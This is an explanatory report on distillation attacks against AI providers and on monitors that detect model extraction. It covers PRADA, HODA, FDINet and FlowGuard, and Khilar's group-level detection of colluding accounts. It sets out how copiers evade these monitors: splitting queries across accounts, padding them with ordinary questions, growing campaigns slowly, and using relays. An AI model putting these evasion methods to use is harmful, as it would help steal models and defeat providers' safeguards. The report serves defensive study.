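Copiers particularly want reasoning traces, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported an internal experiment on how much they help a student model. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, so the full traces eliminated about 30% of the failures that remained with summaries. The total benefit of distillation could be much larger or smaller than this advantage, depending on how well the student did before training on Claude's outputs.

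OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar comparison that the company ran for cybersecurity. OpenAI was worried that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive work might pick up skills that are also useful for attacks, but not the teacher's safeguards. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer can normally see. In the other condition, it had access to the teacher's exact traces.

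OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries after the first round of fine-tuning. After additional training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and the student trained on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the additional training as reinforcement learning and the computing as the inference budget, meaning what the student can use to work out its answers. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That seems fair for a copier who stops after fine-tuning or has a large inference budget, but the results are much less encouraging for a copier who continues training and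 has a smaller one.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a student model immediately after distillation, whereas a real copier would keep training it. When they added reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They think hiding the traces is unlikely to work if the visible output is enough to reconstruct them approximately.

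Anthropic's 8.6-point gap is thus probably a better guide to a copier's initial gain than to the finished model's quality. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, so full traces may be most valuable to copiers with little computing power. The evidence is still limited, and OpenAI's result at the largest inference budget suggests that some of the advantage can persist.

### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

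A student's score can rise after distillation because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do only occasionally. Suppose a student fixes a particular bug in 2 of 100 attempts before training on the teacher's worked solutions, and in 60 of 100 afterwards. The training mainly made it more consistent at something it could already do. If it had failed in all of 10,000 attempts before training, it would more likely have learned something new from the solutions.

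Teaching a student model a new skill probably takes far more queries than drawing out one it already has. A student that can already write in a programming language may need only a modest set of examples to learn to check its work before answering. If it wasn't trained on the language, the examples have to cover the language itself. Query limits should therefore do more to slow the teaching of new skills.

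Reinforcement learning works only if the student sometimes succeeds, because a student that always fails earns no reward to learn from. So if reinforcement learning can make up for the missing traces, as Javaheri and colleagues found, the student may already have had much of the ability. But its earlier training on the teacher's visible output could instead have supplied the missing skill, and average scores can't separate the two explanations. A more direct test would identify problems the student never solves in thousands of attempts before distillation, and count how many it solves afterwards.

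### How much of rivals' progress does distillation explain?

In their September 2026 advisory, US agencies describe distillation as the core of some Chinese companies' strategy. Others had made similar claims since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model reportedly trained for about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls for sanctions, quotes two of these claims. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

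These claims are about different things. Sacks said that copying had taken place, and Alperovitch that it had contributed to rivals' progress by an unspecified amount. The agencies' claim concerns strategy, and a company could rely heavily on copying without gaining much from it. Even Just Security concedes that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside. Wildeford also says in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that the amount of capability transferred is unclear.

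Lambert, writing for Interconnects before the experiments on reasoning traces appeared, doubts that distillation is crucial to the skills that Chinese laboratories add after pretraining. He accepts that it can greatly improve a skill for which a laboratory has no training programme of its own. But the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computing to generate the student model's own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those. Published Chinese research also shows that these laboratories are very good at reinforcement learning.

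This argues strongly against the idea that a rival can simply copy a frontier model's abilities. It's weaker against using Claude to write tasks and grade attempts, since those are inputs to reinforcement learning. The later experiments don't settle the matter either. If student models can do nearly as well without the hidden traces, the traces matter less than the American companies feared, but ordinary answers may matter more.

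Chinese companies also have other ways to catch up. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation alongside industrial espionage and efforts to close the gap in computing, which include smuggling chips, renting hardware abroad and making chips at home. Just Security cites a senior US official who said DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Lambert sees API access partly as a substitute for such chips, because the answers a company buys were produced with someone else's computing. Measuring how much distillation contributed would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do.

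The accused companies have said little. Moonshot denied in July 2026 that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In October Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The most prominent defence of distillation came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who called it an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restrictions would put the US at a disadvantage.

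The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that outside researchers, including some from the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute, used 90 questions to test Kimi K3 for signs of copying. When they gave it the opening words of a hidden reasoning trace from Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, it sometimes continued in a strikingly similar way. A DeepSeek model and an American open model, Inkling, showed no such resemblance to Claude. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Even if Moonshot did train K3 on these traces, the resemblance doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without them.

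## Can a provider recognise copying from one account's queries?

A few hundred requests from one account may form a pattern that honest customers' requests don't, even if no single request reveals copying. Researchers have looked for such patterns mainly in queries to image classifiers, models that identify what a picture shows.

### Measuring the distance between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detection method that later researchers have used as a benchmark. Honest customers send whatever pictures they have, while a copier with few pictures makes more by altering them in controlled steps, chosen to learn as much as possible from each answer. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the team expected the distances between honest queries to do the same. The copier's fixed steps should produce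 a different distribution.

When an image arrives, the monitor records the model's label for it, such as "stop sign", and finds the closest earlier image from the same account with the same label. It measures distance pixel by pixel. If images had only two pixels, with brightnesses of 10 and 20 in one image and 13 and 24 in the other, the distance would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. The monitor adds the distance to the closest image to the account's list. To save memory, it stores the new image only if it is far enough from those already stored.

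Once the list has more than 100 distances, the monitor drops extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well numbers fit a bell curve:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢx*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, *x̄* is their mean, and *aᵢ* are fixed weights from statistical tables. *W* is near 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one. The monitor raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold the provider has chosen.

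Here is an invented example with only ten distances per account:

| Account | Distances, in order | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 3.2, 3.9, 4.3, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.4, 5.7, 6.1, 6.7 | 0.997 |
| Copier | 2.0 (seven times), 4.3, 5.0, 5.7 | 0.653 |

With ten values, the numerator depends on five gaps, starting with the largest minus the smallest, then the second largest minus the second smallest, and so on. The honest customer's gaps are 3.5, 2.2, 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2. Multiplying them by the weights 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399 and adding the results gives 3.126, which squared is 9.77. The squared differences from the mean add up to 9.80, so *W* is 9.77/9.80, or 0.997. For the copier, who altered seven pictures by the same amount, *W* is 12.98/19.88, or 0.653. A threshold of 0.95 would flag the copier but not the honest customer.

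Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a model that reads handwritten digits and another that recognises German traffic signs. On the digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries, soon after the copier switched from real pictures to altered ones at query 100. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third attack, which began with thousands of random inputs. PRADA raised no false alarms in any block of 50 honest queries.

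PRADA had more trouble with the traffic signs. At a threshold of 0.87 it again raised no false alarms, but it missed an attack the team had designed, because the attack's larger steps happened to produce natural-looking distances between queries. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but also set off many false alarms when the team simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every service.

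The test also leaves very simple models unprotected, because it starts only after collecting 100 distances. Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression, so they would have finished before the test began.

### Similar, difficult and unfamiliar queries

PRADA uses stateful detection, in which the monitor stores an account's earlier queries and compares new ones with them. SEAT is another example, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes as a neural network trained to measure similarity between queries. It is designed to detect accounts that send many variations of the same picture, so it relies on the copier needing such variations.

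Even when detection works, the copier has already received some answers. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) measures how good the resulting copies are. Against a clothing classifier, one attack using unrelated natural images produced a copy that scored about 57% with the defence in place, compared with 80% after 100,000 queries without it. One attack using altered images produced a copy that scored 63% with the defence and 69% without it, so detection hardly reduced what that copier gained.

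*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) measures how difficult an account's queries are for the model. The provider saves several versions of the model during training and runs each query through all of them. Suppose there are five versions. If all five label a picture "ship", its difficulty is 0. If their labels are, in order, "frog", "cat", "ship", "cat" and "ship", the label settles only at the last version, so the difficulty is 4. Pictures like those in the training data tend to be easy, while artificial or unrelated pictures tend to be hard.

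HODA counts how many of an account's queries fall at each level of difficulty and compares these counts with those for honest use. In tests on two image classifiers, a version with 11 saved models caught every simulated copier after 100 queries and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of honest sequences of the same length. It stores only 11 numbers per account, whereas PRADA stored hundreds of images. But it runs every query through all 11 models, which would be very expensive for a provider of large language models.

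*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's internal calculations to look for unfamiliar queries. If the model labels a picture "aeroplane", the monitor compares the numbers inside the model's layers with those for typical aeroplane pictures from the training data. A second, much smaller network uses the differences to score each query, and the monitor averages the scores over a batch. With batches of 50, FDINet detected between 80% and 100% of the copying in tests of six attacks on four models. It wrongly flagged at most 4.1% of honest batches.

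PRADA detected no copying at that batch size, but the comparison is unfair because PRADA doesn't run its test on so few queries. With 500 queries, it caught at least 97% of copying that used altered images and at most 39% of other copying.

HODA and FDINet both assume that honest queries resemble the training data, and both simulate honest customers mainly with test images from the same datasets. Real customers send blurred photographs and pictures of objects the developer never thought of, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

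### One account or a hundred

All these methods judge an account on a run of queries, so a copier can weaken them by spreading queries across more accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by scoring each query separately, with no record of who sent it.

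FlowGuard uses a normalising flow to score each query. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data and can also run in reverse. Running it in reverse on a query gives a log-likelihood, a score for how probable that query would be among legitimate ones. FlowGuard blocks queries that score below a threshold. In one example with a threshold of 5,000, five legitimate images scored between about 8,500 and 16,900, and five artificial ones scored below −1,300.

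The team designed FlowGuard for systems that detect intruders in energy networks but tested it on a standard set of small photographs. They used two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, in which the copier has no pictures and trains a network to invent useful queries. Each test had 200 copying queries and 200 honest ones. The copying queries came either from one account or from 100:

| Defence | MAZE queries caught: 1 account / 100 accounts | DisGUIDE queries caught: 1 account / 100 accounts | Honest queries flagged |
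|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 84% / 0% | 83% / 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 55% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 97% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 17% |

PRADA's fall to zero was inevitable, because 200 queries spread over 100 accounts is only two per account. A real campaign might give it more queries per account. Accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is enough to run the test but not necessarily enough to show copying.

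FDINet did much worse in tests by Schwarzer and colleagues than in the original experiments by Yao and colleagues. One reason may be that Schwarzer's team counted errors on individual queries, while Yao's averaged over batches. Against MAZE, FDINet flagged about as many honest queries as copying ones, which is no better than guessing.

FlowGuard's results didn't depend on the number of accounts, but it flagged 17% of honest queries. If the travel firm sent 1,000 reviews in a day, a monitor with that error rate would block about 170 of them. A provider could respond to a flag more gently, for example with a proof-of-work puzzle, which makes the customer's computer do extra calculation before it gets an answer. The evidence is also thin, because the team ran each condition once, on one dataset and one target model, and tested only attacks with invented queries. The team acknowledges that a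 copier who designed queries with FlowGuard in mind might narrow the gap in scores.

### When the queries look ordinary

These monitors detect side effects of how the copier obtained the queries. Altered pictures are spaced regularly from one another, and invented or unrelated pictures are unlike those the model was trained on. A copier with a large collection of suitable real pictures may leave neither sign.

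In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' tests on one classifier, PRADA caught about 95% of copiers who altered images, after 500 queries each, but under 5% of those who sent natural images from other public collections. *D-ADD* (2025) also finds PRADA insensitive to copying with natural images. HODA and FDINet detect it better because images from another collection usually still differ noticeably from the model's training data, but FDINet was weakest where the two overlapped.

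Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, built a detector that caught up to 99% of queries taken from unrelated pictures. They concluded that neither it nor any other existing detector would work if the copier's pictures came from the same distribution as the training data. That conclusion covers PRADA, whose four creators were all on the team. Pictures from the training distribution can also produce a better copy, so the data most useful to a copier may be the hardest to detect.

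A copier who knows the test can also dilute the useful queries with harmless ones. In Juuti and colleagues' simulations, this took roughly three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Against FDINet, it raised the total to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original number of queries. HODA could still catch most attacks when 90% of the queries were normal if it monitored queries for long enough, and that much dilution multiplies the copier's bill by ten.

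Those multiples would seriously deter a copier who had to pay for the harmless queries. But a relay's other customers already send and pay for ordinary requests, so the dilution may cost some copiers nothing.

A copier can also make the useful queries themselves look more familiar to the model. Yao and colleagues simulated this by giving a copier some of the training images and a publicly available network. In the worst case, FDINet's detection of one natural-image attack fell from 80% to 32%. They call the effect a slight decrease, which seems too generous, though detection of attacks with invented images stayed near 100%.

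An unfamiliar query is even harder to define for a language model, because people ask a chatbot about almost anything, while a traffic-sign model has a narrow purpose. Yao and colleagues expect their method to transfer to language models but haven't tested it there. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns to real chat traffic, with each account sending only as much as an ordinary user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the copying, which is a strong reason to examine groups of accounts together.

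### A limit on any efficient observer

A better statistical test may not always reveal copying. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that some models can be copied with queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from random ones. In 2023 Karchmer built on this work with a theorem about "observational" defences, which try to recognise copying by analysing a customer's queries.

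The models are decision trees, flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that end in a prediction. Each input is a string of ones and zeros, which might record whether a loan applicant has a job, owns a home and so on. The result covers trees of polynomial size, which grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. An observer is efficient if its computing time is limited in the same way.

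The argument relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Suppose someone secretly chooses the first, third and fourth positions in a string of four bits. In the string 1101, those positions contain 1, 0 and 1. Their sum is 2, which is even, so the answer is 0; if the sum were odd, the answer would be 1. Given enough strings and correct answers, anyone could find the secret positions with ordinary algebra, much as the copier found the lender's weights. But if a random share of the answers are wrong, the errors spread through the algebra, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find a long secret. For decision trees, Canetti and Karchmer need a stronger assumption, that the problem remains hard even for algorithms given considerably more time.

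The copier starts with queries that would reveal the tree's structure and adds a mask to each. The masks are generated from a noisy parity problem whose secret only the copier knows, and they make the queries look like random strings. Because of the noise, the copier can't decode every answer, but it can use the secret to find patterns across all of them and build a model about as accurate as the best decision tree of that size.

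If an efficient monitor could distinguish these masked queries from honest random ones, anyone could feed it strings of unknown origin and use its alarms to tell whether they came from a noisy parity problem, which would break the assumption. So if the assumption is true, no such monitor exists, whether it measures distance, difficulty, likelihood or anything else. An efficient monitor would have to let both the copier and the honest customer through, or stop both. Linking the copier's accounts wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the monitor sees every query and answer.

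This is a serious objection to any claim that query monitoring can guarantee protection, but it is much weaker evidence about how often monitoring works in practice. The assumption is unproved, and the argument only works if honest queries look random, while people send language models meaningful text. Masked queries made of random characters would stand out immediately. Canetti and Karchmer's proof doesn't show how to disguise them as hotel reviews or coding questions, or that anyone could copy a large neural network this way.

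Even for a decision tree, "efficient" copying could take more queries than a daily limit allows. In the proof, the observer sees only queries and answers, but a provider may also know who pays for an account, when it opened and which other accounts share its phone number.

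## Can it recognise copying spread over many accounts?

Providers can sometimes link accounts through a shared payment card, device or network address. Operators of large networks of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", have a strong incentive to use different details for each account. If they succeed, the provider's only evidence is the questions the accounts ask, and no single account has asked enough to stand out.

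### Comparing today's traffic with the past

The simplest response is to pool queries across accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests whether the mix of topics in a window of 1,500 queries, from one customer or many, differs from that of past honest traffic.

Their detector first runs each query through a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two samples are:

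score = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the past sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

Two samples of honest traffic score about zero. If a window contains only copying and the three averages are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, the score is 0.50 + 0.40 − (2 × 0.35), or 0.20. The team set the threshold by comparing honest samples with one another and taking the score that 95% of the comparisons stayed below, so the detector needs no examples of copying.

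In tests on 14 combinations of copying and honest queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught every window in which the copier had sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of those with a 10% share and 59% of those with a 5% share. Detection falls quickly as the copier's share shrinks, because the expected score depends on the square of that share. At 5%, the expected score drops from the 0.20 above to 0.0005, which chance variation can easily hide. Larger windows help by averaging out that variation. In a smaller test, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500.

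The past sample has to be free of copying queries. When Liu and colleagues included 1% copying queries in it, detection of windows with a 5% share of copying fell by about half. When they included 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% share of copying, because the windows with copying now matched the past sample better than the honest ones did.

A copier can also choose questions that resemble honest traffic. In one experiment, this cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also cut the copy's accuracy at judging film reviews from 76% to 67%. PRADA, the distance test for images, could not distinguish copiers from honest users on text, and flagged about half of each group.

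Most of the honest queries in these tests came from fixed datasets of news stories, film reviews and reading questions, whereas real traffic changes from week to week. When Khilar ran a version of the test on real chats, with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks, they occurred in 11.6%. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so the provider still has to work out which accounts caused it.

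### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's own monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries have shifted in the same direction. The tests used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar then replaced some of the accounts with 50 colluding ones that sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or 33 each.

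The monitor first gives every account a topic fingerprint. A sentence encoder turns each query into a point that represents its meaning, and the monitor applies 300 random probes to the account's points. Each probe turns every point into an arrow one unit long, with similar queries producing arrows in similar directions, and adds the arrows together. The arrows for four algebra problems might add up to nearly four units, while those for four questions about algebra, cooking, tax and football would largely cancel out.

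Next, the monitor compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks of traffic. If *F* is the fingerprint, *n* the account's number of queries and *μ* the average fingerprint of one ordinary query, it calculates

(*F* − *nμ*)/√*n*

and rescales each part of the result by how much that part normally varies. A topic doesn't look suspicious merely because it is popular, and slow changes in what people ask about have little effect.

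The third step is to search for accounts that deviate from normal in the same way. With a fingerprint of only two numbers, for example, a colluder who asks only maths questions might deviate by (8, 6), which has a length of 10. If ordinary questions replace half of the maths, the deviation shrinks to roughly (4, 3), with a length of 5. An innocent student who asks only about chemistry might deviate by (−12, 16), with a length of 20, so a monitor that weighs accounts by the size of their deviations would pick the student. Dividing each deviation by its length gives (0.8, 0.6) for the colluder in both cases, so 50 such accounts still point in the same direction, while the student is a single account pointing in another.

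Khilar calls this method hollowed selection. The monitor removes the drift that accounts shared that week, compares the directions of every pair of accounts, and blanks out each account's comparison with itself. It then extracts the strongest shared pattern, the leading eigenvector of the table of comparisons, which gives each account a weight. The suspect group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

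The monitor measures how concentrated the group's queries are, relative to unrelated queries, both across broad topics and at the level of near-identical wording. The group's score is the natural logarithm of the first value divided by the second. A group that is 12 times as concentrated as normal across topics but only 1.5 times as concentrated in wording scores log(12/1.5), or 2.08. A company whose staff paste the same template might have values of 12 and 10, for a score of 0.18.

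This score seems to respond to any group that moves together into a topic ordinary users rarely ask about. Khilar chose it in the belief that copying datasets cover a topic without repetition while honest groups repeat themselves a lot, but experiments disproved that explanation. An earlier version of the monitor caught school maths questions written by people more often than AI-generated ones, and rephrasing each problem several times hardly affected detection.

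Finally, the monitor sets its threshold from the scores of whole past weeks. Khilar warns against the common shortcut of simulating normal traffic by mixing accounts from different weeks, because this breaks up the groups of honest accounts that the monitor must not flag. The threshold also needs updating, since thresholds from early weeks produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%.

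### The benign-coordination barrier

Honest users' activity can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A detector can catch a copying campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than the most unusual group of honest users that week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

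More precisely, for a monitor that scores groups and flags the highest score, the barrier is the score that the top honest group stays below in all but a share *α* of weeks. Here *α* is the weekly false-alarm rate that the provider will accept. If the top honest group scores below 3.1 in 99 weeks out of 100, the barrier at *α* = 1% is 3.1. A campaign that scores 3.0 goes undetected, even if almost every other group that week scored below 1. The barrier depends only on honest traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign.

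The limit is firmer when honest users sometimes behave exactly as the campaign does. If a group of such users appears in a share *π* of ordinary weeks, a query-based test with false-alarm rate *α* can catch the campaign in at most *α*/*π* of weeks. With *α* = 1% and *π* = 5%, that is one week in five. The provider can catch more only by accepting more false alarms.

Any remaining difference between the campaign and honest traffic can still help detect the campaign, given enough time. If each week adds evidence *D* on average, the best possible test with a false-alarm rate of *α* needs about log(1/*α*)/*D* weeks. At *α* = 1% and *D* = 0.5, this is about nine weeks, and halving *D* doubles the wait.

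Khilar also calculated how much a very cautious copier could collect. About 1.48% of WildChat queries fell in the useful maths region, so 19,680 ordinary queries over twelve weeks would include roughly 291 useful ones. If an ideal monitor already knew which accounts to watch, the copier could add only about 51 more useful queries before detection became likely. This number grows with the square root of the traffic, so doubling it would take four times as many queries overall. Real monitors don't know which accounts to watch, so the bound is much too optimistic about how well monitoring limits copying in practice.

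### One test on 17 unseen weeks

Khilar designed the monitor on 24 weeks of data and looked at the results repeatedly, so they were no longer a fair test. Khilar therefore ran the final version once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks. The comparison included a version that weights accounts by the size of their deviations and another that examines up to 20 groups by direction and keeps the highest score.

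| What the weekly sample contained | By size | By direction (hollowed selection) | Up to 20 groups by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Colluders sending questions from a maths dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, with ordinary questions in place of half | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Colluders sending real users' questions, with extra weight on maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
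| Ten honest accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Three honest accounts running the benchmark | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Hollowed selection was the only one of the three that still caught campaigns padded with ordinary questions. Its detection rate ranged from 50% to 57%, depending on which questions Khilar drew. It reached 89% with a different sentence encoder and 96% when the samples included every account with at least five queries that week.

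The false-alarm rate per weekly sample was about 2%, twice the intended rate. Khilar drew many samples from each week, and the false alarms in the main test came from only two or three of the 17 weeks, so the true rate could be quite different. At 2% a week, a provider that acted on the first alarm would have about a 28% chance of at least one false alarm within 16 weeks.

Coordination among honest users had also risen since the development weeks. Khilar measured the ratio of the strongest shared pattern in real traffic to the strongest one after shuffling queries between accounts. It was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. The ratio changed this much within months on the same chat service, so a provider can't safely use a threshold set on someone else's traffic.

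### What did the undetected campaigns learn?

Missing a campaign matters less if the copier learns little from it. To measure how much a copier would learn, Khilar fine-tuned a small language model (360 million parameters) on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 3.5% of 400 school maths problems.

With 3,000 queries, the plain maths campaign raised the score by 10.4 percentage points and the half-padded one by 7.6. The campaign of reweighted real questions, which escaped all three detectors almost every week, added only 2.2 points. The best undetected campaign used maths problems that another model had rewritten in the style of WildChat users. It added 4.4 points, or 42% of the plain campaign's gain.

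That 42% is uncertain. The undetected campaigns gained between 1.1 and 4.4 points, or 4 to 18 problems out of 400. Khilar used one student model of this kind, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign, and took the answers from existing datasets and chat logs instead of querying a live teacher. The model that rewrote the questions was also small, and only 7.9% of its attempts passed as real users' messages, though a frontier model would probably succeed more often.

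Hiding the copying also doesn't reduce the student's gains if the student already has the skill. A different student, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900, and replacing half of them with ordinary questions made no measurable difference. Anyone drawing out an existing skill can therefore run a small, well-hidden campaign. The 42% applies only to teaching a new skill.

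Detection can also come too late. The monitor caught the plain campaign in its first week, but the copier already had about 1,640 answers, enough to raise the small student's score by 8.8 points. A stricter rule accumulates evidence and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With the version that weighs accounts by size, this rule took about three weeks to catch the campaign, and by then the gain was 12.7 points. Khilar didn't test this rule with hollowed selection.

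### Where the monitor fails

The most serious failure occurs when colluders are a small share of accounts. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and free of excessive false alarms when they made up 2.5% or less. In the main tests, the 50 colluders made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a sample, but a large provider might have 50 among 100,000 accounts, which is 0.05%.

In populations of up to 10,000 accounts, which Khilar assembled from different weeks, the true set of colluders still scored above the threshold, but the monitor picked honest groups instead. When the monitor examined up to 20 groups and Khilar set thresholds with hindsight, it found at least 93% of unpadded campaigns. With thresholds that a provider could have set in advance, the false-alarm rate was 5% at best. Splitting the population into small samples failed in all 352 tests, because each sample then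 held only one colluder and there was no group to find.

A customer testing a model before buying it also looks like a copier. In the frozen test, hollowed selection always flagged ten honest accounts that were running a maths benchmark. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a group of accounts, but poor grounds for banning them.

Campaigns that grew gradually were much harder to catch than ones that started at full size. When a campaign built up over the eight weeks before the test, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detectors caught almost nothing. Detection fell for the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' test with a contaminated past sample. The threshold is the score that 99% of past samples stayed below, so once more than 1% of those samples contain the campaign, the campaign's own scores set the threshold. Keeping an older, untouched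 copy of the history helped somewhat in an earlier experiment, but it also caused more false alarms.

Relays may be the hardest case. They forward real customers' questions, so they never run short of questions that are both useful and convincing. If a relay's accounts ask questions in exactly the same pattern as ordinary users' accounts, a monitor that uses only queries can't tell them apart. A relay that mixes many people's conversations in one account might still leave a detectable pattern, but Khilar didn't simulate such a relay.

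The data have limits as well. WildChat consists of consumer chats, but much copying goes through APIs, where honest customers run automated jobs and may coordinate far more than chat users do. Several people can also share an internet address, and one person can use several. The tests left out accounts with very few queries, which a patient copier might use to avoid detection. Khilar considers measurements on a real provider's logs the most important next step.

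### Forty-five colluders and a hundred innocents

Even an excellent monitor can flag mostly innocent people if colluders are rare. Suppose 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are colluding, and a monitor catches 90% of colluders with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per account. It flags 45 colluders. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,950 accounts, which is about 100 innocent ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged accounts are guilty:

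45/(45 + 100) ≈ 31%

If the provider runs the monitor every week, it must review about 100 innocent accounts each time. Khilar's own estimate is similar. At the error rate measured in whole weekly populations, the version that examines up to 20 groups would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week out of 100,000.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few colluders. Raising detection from 90% to 100% adds only five colluders to the list. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% per account removes 90 innocent accounts from it and makes about 82% of the flags correct. The share of correct flags also depends on the size of the campaign. If 20,000 of a million accounts were colluding, the original monitor would flag 18,000 of them and 980 innocent accounts, so about 95% of its flags would be correct.

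In October 2026 Anthropic put the false-positive rate of its safeguards at less than 0.1%, but The Straits Times, which reported the figure, doesn't specify whether it applies to requests or accounts. If the rate were 0.1% per request, the travel firm from earlier, which sends 1,000 honest requests a day, would trigger one false alarm a day on average. If it were 0.1% per account, about one such firm in a thousand would trigger any false alarms at all.

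### Finding the rest of a campaign from its timing

A provider can avoid much of this problem by starting from accounts it already has good reason to suspect. In Khilar's development tests, when the version that weights accounts by size raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, tries to find the other accounts run by the same operator from when each request arrived and when its answer finished, both of which a provider can log. Anyone running many accounts needs software, which Khilar calls a dispatcher, to decide which account sends each request. The dispatcher usually runs a fixed number of workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends another. With eight workers and 40 accounts, at most eight accounts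 are busy at once, and whenever one goes quiet another soon becomes active, whereas independent users don't take turns in this way.

Khilar measures turn-taking with a ratio,

*R* = Var(*N*)/Σ Var(*Xᵢ*)

where *Xᵢ* is the number of requests that account *i* has in progress, *N* is the total for the group, and Var is the variance over time. Take two accounts that are each busy half the time. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.5. If they are independent, the variance of the total is also 0.5, and *R* is 1. If they alternate perfectly, the total is always one and never varies, so *R* is 0. For eight workers who are each busy 80% of the time and choose among 40 accounts at random, *R* is about 0.2.

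The method extends a list of suspected accounts by ranking every other account on how well its activity fits theirs. It can look for accounts that are busy when the suspects are idle, that start a request just after a suspect's answer ends, or that are busy at the same moments as the suspects. It chooses between these three measures by hiding each known suspect in turn and checking which measure ranks the hidden ones highest.

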